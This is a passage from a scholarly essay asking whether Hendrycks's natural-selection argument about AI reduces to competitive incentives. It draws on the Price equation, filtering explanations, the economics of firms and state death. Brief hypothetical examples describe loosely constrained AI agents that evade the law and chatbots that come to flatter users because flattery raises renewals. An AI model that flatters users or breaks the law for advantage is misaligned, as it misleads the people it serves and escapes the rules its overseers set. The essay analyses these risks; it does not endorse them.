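Even a nonzero covariance term may have little to do with the trait. Loose designs might grow faster because the company that makes them has a better sales team. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, conclude that the equation is causally neutral, and that its terms correspond to causes only under additional assumptions. They use the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a trait, which occurs whenever the trait correlates with fitness, and selection *for* it, which occurs only when the trait causes the difference in fitness.

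Hendrycks allows for this in his appendix, where he states the conditions for natural selection more carefully. He requires a covariance between the trait and the amount of information an individual leaves behind, and adds that the trait must be partly responsible for it. This added requirement improves on the bare equation. For AI products, though, it is met only if buyers choose a loose design because it is loose, and the equation cannot show whether they do.

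Dividing the credit between selection and redesign is also harder than the equation's two terms make it seem. In the example where customers preferred strict designs, the final average would have been 6.4 if nobody had rewritten anything, so rewriting lowered it by 0.8. If both kinds had grown equally, it would have been about 5.33, so the difference in growth raised it by about 0.27. These effects add up to −0.53, but the average fell by only 0.4. The totals differ because the causes interact, since developers loosened the same designs that were gaining customers.

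Okasha and Otsuka point out that comparisons like these assume that fitness does not influence the trait or how it changes in transmission. They think this assumption is realistic in biology, since having more offspring doesn't alter an animal's genes. It is probably false in a software market, where a developer may loosen a design because it is selling badly, or stop loosening it because it is selling well. To work out what would have happened without the difference in sales, one would have to know how developers respond to sales, which is a question about incentives.

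### The equation in economics

Economists have used the equation without treating it as an alternative to explanations by choice. In *Population Thinking, Price's Equation and the Analysis of Economic Evolution* (2004), Esben Sloth Andersen uses it to split change in an industry into a "selection effect" and an "innovation effect." The term "innovation effect" suits firms, where what biologists treat as imperfect copying is often the work of a research department. Andersen regards the split as a way to account for economic evolution and a starting point for explaining it. Stan Metcalfe and Thorbjørn Knudsen have also brought the equation into economics, and Claire El Mouden and colleagues have applied it to culture. Productivity studies similarly separate change within firms from change between them.

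The average of a trait can stay the same while its distribution changes. Andersen and Holm's *The signs of change in economic evolution* extends the Price equation to stabilizing selection, which favors the middle of a range, and diversifying selection, which favors the extremes. Suppose 25 percent of AI deployments score 4, 50 percent score 6 and 25 percent score 8. If buyers then move away from the middle until 40 percent of deployments score 4 and 40 percent score 8, the average is still 6 and the covariance is zero, but the loosest agents' share of the market has grown from 25 to 40 percent. For anyone worried about dangerous agents, that share is probably more useful to track than the average.

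### How far the equation helps Hendrycks

Hendrycks uses the equation to show that Darwinian principles apply outside biology and to justify the three Lewontin conditions.

It serves the second purpose fairly well. Gardner shows that the covariance term equals the variance of the trait times the slope of the best straight line relating fitness to the trait. In case (a) the variance is 4 and the slope is −0.1, since relative fitness falls by 0.1 with each extra point of constraint. Selection would have no effect without variation, which would make the variance zero, or without differences in fitness, which would make the slope zero. Retention matters because changes after selection can undo its effect. If every design in case (a) drifted back to a score of 6 after the year's sales, the second term would be +0.4 and would cancel the selection exactly.

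The first purpose is more doubtful. Hendrycks writes that the equation requires only similarity between successive versions, not copying or reproduction, but strictly speaking it doesn't require similarity either. If the new versions are nothing like the old ones, the second term accounts for the difference and the two sides are still equal. So being able to write the equation for AI systems is no evidence that natural selection is shaping them. Hendrycks's appendix lists ten examples of generalized Darwinism, including legal systems, musical genres and car designs. The equation holds for car designs, but it would also hold if a government ministry decided how many cars of each design to build.

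The Price equation also doesn't determine the direction of change, which the Lewontin conditions leave open, because the slope can have either sign. With a slope of +0.1 and no rewriting, the average in the example would rise to 6.4.

Hendrycks also cites a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher, which he summarizes as the claim that the rate of adaptation is proportional to variation. Frank explains that Fisher's theorem covers only part of the change in average fitness, the part that comes from shifts in gene frequency while each gene's average effect stays fixed. The effects of AI traits may not stay fixed for long. For example, agents that evade the law might do well while rare but badly once regulators start looking for them.

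The tangled descent of AI systems, which Boudry and Friederich raised as an objection, also makes fitness hard to calculate in practice, because one has to know which earlier systems influenced which later ones, and how strongly. Nettle, borrowing a remark from Godfrey-Smith, warns that something with too many parents in effect has no parents.

### Is the equation empty?

The Price equation's best-known critic, the economist Matthijs van Veelen, has compared it to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponent. In *What is the price of using the Price equation in ecology?* (Bourrat, Godsoe and colleagues, 2023), a debate among seven researchers, he sums up the objection as "no assumptions in, no predictions out." He argues that a rewriting of this kind, if true by definition, can be either general or meaningful, but not both.

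*The Generalized Price Equation* (van Veelen, 2024) develops the point by deriving a family of similar equations, one for each statistical model of how fitness depends on a trait. All of them are true of any data, but van Veelen considers each meaningful only if its model generated the data. The original equation, when written with a slope, corresponds to the model in which fitness changes linearly with the trait.

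Suppose three agent designs score 4, 6 and 8 for strictness, each has a third of the deployments, and their relative fitness is 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8. The covariance between score and fitness is about −0.13 and the slope is −0.05. Loosening the strictest design would help it spread, as the negative slope suggests, but a developer who loosened the middle one from 6 to 4 would give up the highest fitness in the market. Gardner insists that the equation doesn't assume a linear relationship, and he is right that slope times variance still gives the correct contribution of selection to the change in the average score. Van Veelen's warning is about reading the slope as the effect of changing a design.

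Even a correct model doesn't help much when there are few observations. In Van Veelen's example, one organism has a gene and two offspring, and another lacks the gene and has no offspring. The slope is 2, but a single pair is too little evidence to infer that the gene adds two offspring. The two designs in case (a) are no better as evidence about constraints, because they may also differ in price, speed and brand.

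Defenders mostly accept that the equation is an identity but deny that this makes it useless. Gardner answers the football joke by imagining a child who is learning the game and needs to be told what winning consists of. He thinks the equation defines selection and was never meant to predict its results. Frank had already discussed the charge of tautology in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), noting that he was, as far as he knew, the first to describe the equation that way. He values the equation for changing how people think about a problem. Luque and Baravalle (2021), in *The mirror of physics*, go further and propose it as the core of a general theory that could unify evolutionary biology.

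Another reply, from *The virial theorem and the Price equation* (2023), is that the Price equation is mathematically equivalent to the virial theorem, which physicists have regarded as a powerful tool since its use in the discovery of dark matter in 1933. This shows that an identity can be useful. However, the astronomer Fritz Zwicky could infer unseen matter from the speeds of galaxies only because he also used the law of gravity and assumed that the cluster was not flying apart. The example therefore supports van Veelen's demand for assumptions as much as it answers his complaint.

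*The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* reports that in 1973 Price told the biologist W. D. Hamilton that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not separate selection pressure from the properties of the population. The example shows what he may have meant. If the two designs had scored 7 and 5, the same slope of −0.1 would have lowered the average by only 0.1 instead of 0.4. A large fall may mean that buyers strongly prefer loose agents, or just that the agents on sale differ widely.

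Bourrat, a philosopher in the 2023 debate, thinks one camp wants understanding and the other wants predictions that could fail. This matters for the argument about AI because Hendrycks is making a prediction. To get a prediction from case (a), we have to assume that the growth rates will last. If loose designs keep growing by a factor of 1.5 and strict ones by 1.0, the average will fall to about 5.23 in the second year. The Price equation gives no reason to expect the rates to last, and as long as people are doing the buying, that reason has to come from their incentives.

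### Equivalent equations, different explanations

A long dispute within biology suggests caution about taking this as support for the incentive account. Biologists have offered kin selection and group selection as rival explanations of altruism. According to Gardner, the Price equation largely settled the dispute by showing that both describe the same thing, since one can divide the same covariance in either way. Van Veelen and colleagues disagree. In *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent*, they report a simple model for which the equivalence fails.

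Okasha and Otsuka show why algebra alone can't resolve such a dispute. A herd of fast deer will do better than a herd of slow deer, so speed and success vary together across herds, and the Price equation can include a separate group term for this. That term would be the same whether the herd does well only because each fast deer escapes its own predators or because fast deer protect their companions.

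With AI, too, we can describe a fall in constraints as selection among designs or as a series of purchases, but this doesn't prove that the two accounts explain equally much. A defender of the restatement still has to show that the buyers' aims explain the growth rates, including those of traits that no buyer was looking for.

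## Can filtering explain a pattern when every actor chose on purpose?

Filtering can help explain a pattern even when every company chose on purpose, because the pattern depends on which companies survive as well as on their reasons. Suppose most AI companies come to release new systems after only a few weeks of safety testing, and each chose its schedule deliberately. If companies that tested for longer ran out of money, their failure helps explain why most of the remaining companies test so briefly, even if no survivor thought about it.

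### Three kinds of explanation

In an intentional explanation, people act because of what they want and believe. In this case, managers test for only a few weeks because they expect to win customers by releasing early.

The philosopher Robert Nozick was interested in patterns that look designed but are not. *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (Nozick, 1994) returns to two processes that he had described twenty years earlier. In a filtering process, something eliminates whatever does not fit the pattern. In an equilibrium process, each participant adjusts to local conditions, which changes the conditions for its neighbors, and the adjustments together produce the pattern. Natural selection is a filtering process, while Schelling's model of segregation is an equilibrium process, because people move house and nobody is eliminated.

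Filtering and competitive incentives could each produce short testing. Companies might choose their schedules for unrelated reasons, and investors might then abandon the slow ones. Or two companies might each want to release a month before the other. If one plans twelve months of testing, the other cuts its own plan to eleven, and the first then goes down to ten. Without either company failing, they reach two months, which neither wanted, and stop there because a system tested for any less would not work.

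The processes can also combine. Nozick notes that the pattern some participants produce by adjusting may filter others. Once AI companies settle on two months of testing, an outside auditor who needs four months will find no clients. Eventually only auditors who can finish in two months will still be in business, though perhaps nobody wanted quick audits.

Nozick used filters to argue against methodological individualism, the view that explanations of social patterns must in the end be about individuals. He imagined a pattern that arises at random in some societies and a filter that eliminates every society without it. The filter explains why all the remaining societies have the pattern, even if we don't know why any one of them does. If nobody can explain the filter by what individuals do, the explanation as a whole isn't individualist.

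The filter that AI companies face consists largely of decisions, such as an investor refusing to provide more money or a customer cancelling. An incentive account that covered only the companies would leave this filter out, but one that included the investors and customers could describe it well. Nozick's argument would count against the restatement only if AI companies faced a filter that did not consist of anyone's choices.

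The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit divided invisible-hand explanations differently in 1978. Her "aggregate" kind shows how separate actions add up to a pattern, while her "functional-evolutionary" kind shows why a practice lasts, given what it does. In *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, Curren (1987) objects that no single form of explanation can cover everything she assigned to the aggregate kind, which includes explaining how things originate. A practice can last for a different reason than the one that started it. For example, a company might first cut its testing in a panic over a rival's launch, then keep the short schedule for years because its investors have come to expect it.

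### Elster's demand for a mechanism

People often explain a practice by its benefits, for example by saying that AI companies publish safety policies because these policies keep regulators away. Philosophers call this a functional explanation. The political theorist Jon Elster accepted functional explanations in biology, where natural selection connects a trait's effects to its later frequency, but he thought social scientists used them far too freely.

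Elster set strict conditions for explaining a practice by its benefit to a group. The practice must actually produce the benefit, the people who maintain the practice must not intend the benefit, and the group must not recognize that the practice causes it. The benefit must also sustain the practice through a causal feedback loop that runs through the group, and anyone offering the explanation should be able to describe that loop. G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who defended functional explanation in Marxist theory, replied that we can have good evidence that a practice exists because of its effects before we know how those effects sustain it.

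Cohen seems right about the evidence, but Elster's demand is still useful in arguments about AI, because it is easy to think of an advantage for any trait and then claim that the trait spread because of it. For example, "Loosely constrained agents spread because they raise profits" could mean that companies with stricter agents closed, that managers foresaw the gain, or that companies copied their successful rivals.

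The mechanism in Hendrycks's story about lawbreaking agents is copying. Whether the explanation is functional or intentional depends on what the copiers know. If they adopt the looser rule because they can see that it makes money, the explanation is intentional. But they may copy a rival's whole design without knowing which part made the money. In that case, the rule's profitability explains why it spread, although nobody adopted it for that reason.

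### The reading test

Sober uses an example to distinguish explaining the makeup of a group from explaining the traits of its members. Suppose a school lets children into a room only if they pass a reading test. The test explains why the room contains only children who can read, but not why any one of them can read, since no child learned to read by taking it. Explaining that would require looking at the child's parents and teachers.

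Suppose that 50 of 100 AI companies test their systems for a few weeks and the other 50 test for a year. Funding becomes scarce, 40 of the slow companies close, and the other 60 companies survive. The share of quick testers rises from 50 to 83 percent. The closures explain the whole rise, but they don't explain why any of the quick companies tested quickly. One may have had an impatient founder, another may have had a contract deadline, and a third may have believed that long tests find nothing.

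These answers are compatible because one is about the group and the other is about a member of it. They would compete if both were meant to explain the rise. Suppose no company had closed, but 33 of the slow ones had switched to quick testing. The share would again be 83 percent, but the explanation would be whatever persuaded those 33 to switch. Closures and changes of strategy are therefore rival explanations of a rise, and the companies' histories could show which is right.

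The answers can also depend on each other. A manager may shorten her tests because she has watched careful rivals close, so her reason is partly a belief about the filter. Fear of closure could keep every company's tests short even if no company ever closed, so a record without closures would not show that the filter was irrelevant.

According to *What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson 2013), Sober held that natural selection cannot explain why an organism has its traits rather than that same organism having different ones. *The negative view of natural selection* rejects the argument for this conclusion because it relies on a flawed counterfactual criterion for explanatory relevance. Under a better criterion, proposed by the philosopher Michael Strevens, selection can help explain an individual's traits.

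The dispute matters for companies mainly after the first round of closures. Suppose a new company hires its engineers from the 60 survivors, and they bring their habits with them. The closures then help explain why this company tests quickly, because they removed most of the places where its staff could have learned to test more slowly.

### Success without foresight

Economists argued over much the same issue about firms in the mid-twentieth century. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, began with a problem for the standard assumption that firms maximize profit. When the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. One action may offer a higher average profit but a bigger risk of loss, so telling a manager to choose the most profitable action is no help. But a firm stays in business if it actually makes a profit, whether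 through good reasoning or luck.

Alchian illustrated this with thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that soon all the travelers still moving will be on it. An onlooker might praise their foresight, though they had none. If someone moved the gasoline to another road, some of the stranded travelers could set off again, and the pattern of traffic would change even though no one changed roads.

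He also warned against treating long survival as evidence of skill. In an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing. If we met only those pairs, we might look for the secret of their success. The same caution applies to an AI company that has outlasted its rivals, at least until we know how many rivals it had.

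Alchian removed all foresight from his model to see what the environment could do alone, though he did not believe that real firms act at random. He then put some foresight back. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, which he thought could explain conventions such as standard markups. Some copy badly and happen to find something better. He concluded that foresight is sufficient but not necessary for economists' predictions to come true.

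The economist Edith Penrose replied in 1952 with a paper against biological analogies in the theory of the firm. Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* explains that she regarded conscious motives, such as the search for profit, as a central cause of what firms do, and saw leaving them out as a reason to give up an analogy. She also thought that calling innovations chance mutations left them unexplained, whereas they make sense as attempts to achieve something.

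Penrose's objection seems unfair to Alchian's full account, which includes motives and deliberate innovation, but it is a good objection to relying on the travelers example alone. Alchian distinguished the probability that someone tries a type of behavior from the probability that the behavior survives once tried. Filtering directly explains only survival. To explain why someone proposed releasing an AI system after three weeks of tests, we need to know what they were trying to do. According to Levallois, Penrose later became friendlier to evolutionary economics and wrote approvingly of its growth.

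### From survival to maximum profit

Friedman (1953) instead used survival to argue that economists may treat firms as if they maximized profit. Critics had complained that businessmen do not and cannot calculate as economic theory assumes. He thought such complaints were largely irrelevant unless the critics had a theory that predicted better. He added that firms whose behavior matches profit maximization, whether through calculation, habit or chance, will prosper and expand, while the others will lose resources.

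The two arguments are easy to confuse. An article on Econlib says that readers have interpreted Alchian through Friedman's broader views on method, even though Friedman repeated Alchian's point that firms cannot deliberately maximize profit in advance. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) reports that evolutionary economists credit Alchian's paper with reviving their approach, while mainstream economists see it as a powerful defense of profit maximization.

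But Alchian's filter is weaker than the one Friedman needed. A firm has to do better than its actual competitors, not as well as possible. Suppose an AI company would earn the most with two weeks of testing, but every existing company tests for six to twelve months. Closures might leave only the companies that test for six months, but they could not produce a company that tests for two weeks, because nobody has tried it. Anyone who says competition will drive safety down to the most profitable level has to explain who will try that level, which again requires a claim about aims.

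In 1964 the economist Sidney Winter set out further conditions that Friedman's defense would have to meet. One is that firms must keep behaving in the way that made them successful, which is Lewontin's condition of retention applied to business. This rules out "chance" as the source of their behavior if they draw again each time. For example, 100 AI companies might toss a coin every year to decide between short and long testing, with half of those that choose long testing failing. At the end of the first year, 50 quick companies and 25 slow ones would remain, so two thirds would be quick. When the 75 survivors tossed again, the quick share would return to about half. If they had kept their first choice, it would have reached 80 percent by the end of the second year.

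Winter also pointed out that filtering works only if profitable firms expand. If the owners of a successful firm take its profits and leave it the same size, less successful firms can keep their share of the market. The link from profit to growth may also be weak in AI, because investors can finance a company's expansion for years while it loses money. The filter then selects for the ability to impress investors, which a company can have without making a profit.

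### Limits without eliminations

In 1962, Gary Becker offered another way to do without rational actors. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* describes his model, in which consumers choose at random among the combinations of goods that use up their budgets. When the price of one good rises, they can afford less of it, so on average they buy less, and the demand curve slopes downward even though nobody has compared prices.

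The model also applies to safety tests. Suppose each company divides $1 million at random between safety tests and everything else, and a test costs $10,000. A company can run anything from 0 to 100 tests, and the average is 50. If the price doubles to $20,000, the average falls to 25. It falls because companies can no longer afford some of the plans they could have chosen before, even though no company has closed or decided that safety matters less.

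The economist Israel Kirzner replied that Becker had not eliminated rationality. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recounts the exchange and notes that Becker's consumers take prices as given. In the example, somebody must have doubled the price of a test, and the random behavior of Becker's buyers does not explain why.

On the blog Fresh Economic Thinking, Cameron Murray draws a bolder lesson from Becker for real estate: what a developer wants doesn't matter, because the market selects for whatever makes money. That may be true of some broad patterns in housing, but it is too strong as a general rule. In the safety example, the average falls by half whatever the companies want, but its starting level depends on what they want. If the companies always spent four fifths of their budgets on tests, their average would fall from 80 to 40.

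### Three counterfactual tests

A practical way to tell these explanations apart is to ask what would happen if the facts were different. The table lists the answers for pure cases.

| Explanation | If the actors had other aims | If failing actors stayed alive | If nobody knew what brings success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | The pattern changes | The pattern persists | The pattern fades |
| Filter | The pattern persists | The pattern disappears | The pattern persists |
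| Equilibrium | The pattern usually changes | The pattern persists | The pattern persists if actors can see and respond to their neighbors |

*Would the pattern persist if the actors' aims changed?* Alchian imagined a survey in which every businessman says that higher wages do not affect how many people he employs. Even if the answers were all accurate, the industry could still come to use less labor. Suppose one factory has 10 workers and 10 machines, and another has 5 workers and 20 machines. A worker costs $100 a day and a machine $50, so each factory spends $1,500 a day, and each sells its output for $1,650. If the wage rises to $120, the first factory's costs rise to $1,700 and the second's to $1,600. The first loses money and closes, so the number of workers per machine in the industry falls from 0.5 to 0.25, even though neither manager replaced workers with machines.

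For AI, the question is whether testing would stay short even if every company's managers wanted it to be thorough. If so, the managers' aims don't sustain the pattern. That doesn't prove that a filter does, because a tight budget could also keep testing short. Other people's aims might also matter. If testing would become longer once investors wanted it to, the filter consists of the investors' choices, and the incentive account's only mistake is to focus on managers instead of investors.

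*Would the pattern persist if failing actors survived?* If someone had brought gasoline to Alchian's stranded travelers, there would still be traffic on every road. Similarly, a government could cover the losses of AI companies that test for a year. If nearly all companies still tested for only a few weeks, closures could not be the reason. But a rescue also changes what managers expect. Those who had cut their tests for fear of closure might lengthen them once they heard about the money, and it would look as though careful companies had been closing when managers had only feared that they would. A rescue that nobody expects would be a cleaner experiment. How often AI companies fail is a separate factual question, but if they hardly ever do, this kind of filter could at most affect testing through fear.

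One test is whether the pattern would persist if nobody knew what brings success. The travelers did not know where the gas stations were, and this did not change the result. But an executive who cuts testing short to launch before a rival must believe that launching early brings success. Researchers can try this test on AI agents in a simulated market by not telling the agents what the market pays for. Copying makes the result harder to interpret, because people can imitate a successful company without knowing why it succeeded. The pattern may then persist even if no company is eliminated and nobody understands what brings success, but it still depends on people wanting to succeed.

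Filtering may explain why chatbots flatter users, even when developers and users all choose on purpose. If developers keep whichever training methods are followed by more subscription renewals, flattery can spread even though neither they nor their users want it or realize that it raises renewals. The outcome would probably have been different if both groups had wanted something else, so the explanation has to include their aims. But flattery would not appear on a complete list of those aims. To discover its role, someone would have to compare the versions that users kept with the ones they dropped.

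## Do firms and states change by dying out or by copying rivals?

Competition can change a population by elimination, when some competitors fail and disappear, or by emulation, when the survivors copy whoever is doing better. Both are common among firms. States now rarely disappear. The leading AI developers have so far copied each other much more than they have failed.

How well Darwinian arguments can be restated as arguments about incentives depends on how much change comes from elimination and how much from copying. Elimination can work without anyone understanding it, as it did with Alchian's travelers. Copying requires someone to notice a rival, judge what made it successful and decide to do the same, and an incentive account describes these steps. The more AI developers loosen restrictions on their systems to match each other, the more their own aims and beliefs explain the change.

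### How industries become more productive

Constraints on AI systems are too recent to study this way, but economists have done it for productivity, the amount a business produces from its inputs. They use census records to follow individual factories for decades and split an industry's productivity growth into three parts. The first comes from surviving factories that improve. The second comes from shifts in market share, because the industry average rises when the more productive survivors grow. The third comes from entry and exit, which raise the average when new factories are more productive than the ones that closed.

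Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, measured how much of the productivity growth in American manufacturing from 1977 to 1987 came from improvement within surviving plants and how much came from plants' entry and exit. Productivity, defined as output relative to labor, capital and materials combined, grew by about 10 percent in the average industry. Improvement within surviving plants accounted for 48 percent of that growth by one method and 65 percent by another. Entry and exit accounted for about a quarter by either method.

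The two methods give different results for plants that improve and grow at the same time. Suppose two plants each have half the market and a productivity of 100. One improves to 120 and its share rises to 60 percent, while the other stays at 100 and shrinks to 40 percent. The industry average rises from 100 to 112. If we weight the first plant's improvement by its starting share, the improvement accounts for 10 of the 12 points (half of 20), and the other 2 arise because the plant that improved also grew. If we weight it by the plant's average share, 55 percent, the improvement accounts for 11 points and the shift in share for 1.

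Foster and colleagues find that using starting shares is cleaner in concept but more sensitive to errors in the data. If a plant's records overstate its output in the final year, the plant will seem both larger and more productive, and this method will count the error as a gain from improving and growing at the same time.

The result for entry and exit is more robust. The plants that closed had produced 22 percent of output in 1977 and were about 4 percent less productive than the survivors. By 1987, productivity was 10 percent above the survivors' 1977 level at the surviving plants and 9 percent above it at the new ones. Replacing a closed plant with a new one therefore raised productivity by about 13 points, compared with 10 for a plant that stayed open. Random closures would not have produced that difference, so the result reflects more than the number of plants that opened and closed.

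In some industries, productivity grows almost entirely because weaker firms close and better ones replace them. The same study covered American auto repair shops between 1987 and 1992, when cars were gaining more electronics and mechanics needed costly diagnostic tools. Output per worker grew by only 2.4 percent. Entry and exit accounted for more than all of that growth, because the surviving shops slightly lowered the average. The shops that closed had been about 16 percent less productive than the survivors. The new shops were 7 percent less productive than the survivors, but more productive than the shops they replaced.

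Steel shows the opposite pattern. In the decade when small "mini-mills" were displacing large integrated ones, many continuing mills shrank and retooled. Labor productivity rose by about 30 percent, and by the starting-share method 93 percent of the rise came from within surviving mills. Steel executives evidently could change their mills to stay in business, while the owner of a two-person repair shop may have lacked both the money and the skills to change much.

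### Why the shares differ between studies

Slovenia's economy grew very fast in the late 1990s, which makes it a good place to see how much estimates of new firms' contribution to productivity growth depend on the method. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, applied three methods to the same manufacturing firms from 1995 to 2000. Labor productivity rose by 50.3 points on a logarithmic scale. New firms contributed 9.9 points by the starting-share method, 4.1 by the average-share method, and minus 2.3 by Melitz and Polanec's own method.

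Melitz and Polanec argue for the new method using an imaginary economy where all firms are equally productive and each improves by 50 points in five years. Over that time, new firms, no better or worse than the rest, replace a fifth of the old ones. The economy would have grown just as much without them. But the starting-share method compares the new firms with the average five years earlier, so it attributes a fifth of 50, or 10 points, to them. Melitz and Polanec compare new firms with survivors in the same year, which gives zero. This seems the better comparison for measuring what replacement added.

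The table shows some of these results as percentages of total growth. For the starting-share method, the middle column includes the gains from plants or firms that both improved and grew.

| Industry and period | Method | Within survivors | Shifts in share | Entry and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturing, 1977–87 | Starting shares | 48 | 26 | 26 |
| US manufacturing, 1977–87 | Average shares | 65 | 10 | 25 |
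| US auto repair, 1987–92 | Average shares | −51 | 42 | 109 |
| Slovenian manufacturing, 1995–2000 | Starting shares | 63 | 6 | 31 |
| Slovenian manufacturing, 1995–2000 | Melitz and Polanec | 65 | 24 | 11 |

The importance of elimination also depends on the length of the period studied. In the American studies that Foster and colleagues reviewed, plants that closed within a year had employed about 2 percent of workers at the start of the period, while plants that closed within ten years had employed 28 percent. Elimination can therefore look trivial from one year to the next and still change an industry substantially within a decade. Its importance also varies with the business cycle. By the average-share method, improvement within plants made up about half of productivity growth in downturns and about 80 percent in upturns, so selection seems to play a larger part relative to learning in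 downturns.

*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) used the same method to compare 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States between 2000 and 2007. In the median industry, shifts in share between firms made up 10 percent of labor productivity growth in France, 9 percent in the United States, 6 percent in the United Kingdom and minus 1 percent in Germany. Nearly all the rest took place within firms. Selection did not appear stronger in the two more market-oriented economies, where one might have expected it to be.

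No industry showed selection in every country. In textiles, shifts in share contributed 57 percent of growth in France but a negative amount in the other three countries. In computers and electronics, they contributed 51 percent in the United Kingdom and about minus 3 percent in Germany.

These figures leave out entry and exit, because Dosi and colleagues could not tell a firm that had closed from one with missing records. They also dropped firms with fewer than 20 employees, which probably hides much of the elimination, since the smallest businesses fail most often. *Sample Bias in Decompositions of Economic Dynamics* (Cherniwchan and Najjar, 2026) shows that applying such decompositions to samples instead of whole populations gives biased results, and that correcting the bias changes the results for India. *Firm-level productivity dynamics in Iceland* (Mosiashvili and Jin, 2025) reports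 that exits raised productivity growth there a great deal.

Dosi and colleagues also tested selection more directly by checking whether productive firms grow faster. Productivity accounted for only 14 to 19 percent of the variation in sales growth in the median industry of each country. Almost all of that came from changes in productivity, as firms tended to grow when they improved but gained little from already being more productive than their rivals. If markets reward productive firms this weakly, "the fittest survive" is a poor guide to which manufacturer will be larger next year.

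### Change within a firm is not always copying

Dosi and colleagues use "within survivors" to cover learning, innovation and imitation together. A factory may improve because its managers copied a rival, its engineers invented something, or its workers got better with practice. The decompositions therefore show how much change elimination can't explain, but not how much of that change is due to emulation.

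Foster and colleagues partly separated learning from selection by following plants that opened between 1972 and 1977. The survivors were about 2 percent less productive than older plants in 1977 but about 2 percent more productive by 1987, after allowing for the general rise in productivity. The plants that failed had started out only slightly less productive than the survivors, and the gap was not statistically reliable for this measure of productivity. The new plants seem to have improved mostly by learning, though the failure of weaker plants plays a clearer role when labor productivity is measured instead.

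The answer also depends on which unit we count, as it did with the Price equation. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006), in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, found that virtually all the growth in retail labor productivity during the 1990s came from new stores displacing much less productive ones. Independent shops were eliminated, while large national chains expanded by opening branches. Managers at headquarters planned these branches, reproducing a format they already knew to be profitable. An incentive account explains the chains' expansion well, but it explains the closures less well because the shopkeepers' aims may not have changed between opening and closing.

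### States that die and states that copy

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz compared states to firms in a market. No government stands above states, so each has to look after itself. He argued that two processes make states more alike. Competition leads them to adopt whatever works, as the other great powers did when they copied the Prussian general staff after Prussia defeated Austria and France. Socialization leads them to adopt the customs of the group, as the Bolsheviks did when they gave up their contempt for diplomacy and began sending ambassadors.

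Firms and states can die out or copy rivals without any people being killed. Waltz remarked that few states die, while many firms do. But states used to die fairly often. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest*, defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died every three years on average, or about 43 in total, when the world had about a third as many states as it has now. Roughly a quarter of all states died violently in that period.

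If state death was a filter, it did little to select for strength. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found only a tenuous relationship between power and survival. The states most at risk were buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland between them in this way. Reforming its army doesn't change a buffer state's location, which is the source of this risk.

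Diplomatic recognition also affected which states survived. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened embassies there, and Fazal says this slight often preceded invasion. So conquerors' decisions about whom they could legitimately conquer eliminated these states, much as decisions by investors and customers largely determine which AI companies survive.

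Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. The exceptions include North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975 and, by Fazal's definition, the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq, which left the borders unchanged. About half of the states that died violently since 1816 later came back, which has no counterpart in natural selection.

Fazal attributes the decline mainly to a norm against conquest, though she also mentions nuclear weapons and growing trade, which gave countries access to foreign resources without war. Her explanation is contested. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, summarizes a book by the political scientist Douglas Lemke, who also counted groups that hold territory without recognition, such as Somaliland. The norm seems to have protected these groups more than sovereign states. It may also be weakening. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes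 the norm as crumbling, though it treats Russia's attempt to capture all of Ukraine as an outlier. Whatever caused the decline, elimination can't explain much of how states have changed since 1945, because so few states have been eliminated.

Armies nevertheless kept changing, and they had often changed by imitation even when conquest was common. In *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), João Resende-Santos studied Argentina, Brazil and Chile. Chile had just defeated Peru and Bolivia when it hired a German officer, Emil Körner, in 1885 to rebuild its army on the Prussian model. Argentina, which had a border dispute with Chile, also brought in German instructors. Brazil looked to Germany at first too, but turned to France after Germany lost the First World War. None of the three had to be conquered before it copied the winners of European wars.

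States that copied other armies did not always know which features mattered. Chile's army adopted Prussian uniforms and parade marches, which probably did little to make it stronger in battle.

Other states have decided not to copy a successful rival. Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far an armed force must reorganize to use it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but few navies ever built a carrier fleet. Most could not afford one or would have had to retrain too many officers, so they relied on allies or on cheaper ways to threaten an enemy's ships. These navies judged whether to copy and survived without carriers, whereas a process of elimination would have destroyed them.

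### Turnover and copying among AI developers

Some AI companies fail. Builder.ai, a Microsoft-backed British company that sold AI-assisted app development, became insolvent in May 2025. But few of the developers that train the most capable models have disappeared. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all competing at the start of 2025 and are still in business.

Acquisitions have been more common than bankruptcies, and they aren't clearly a form of elimination. In July 2025 Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which made a coding tool, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company within days. Windsurf ceased to be an independent competitor, but its methods may have spread, because its product and people went on to influence Google and Cognition.

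Methods spread quickly between surviving firms. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, in September 2024. By the end of February 2025, Google, DeepSeek, Anthropic and xAI had all released reasoning models. By comparison, Foster and colleagues cite studies of manufacturing in which knowledge of a new technology took years to spread between firms that made similar products.

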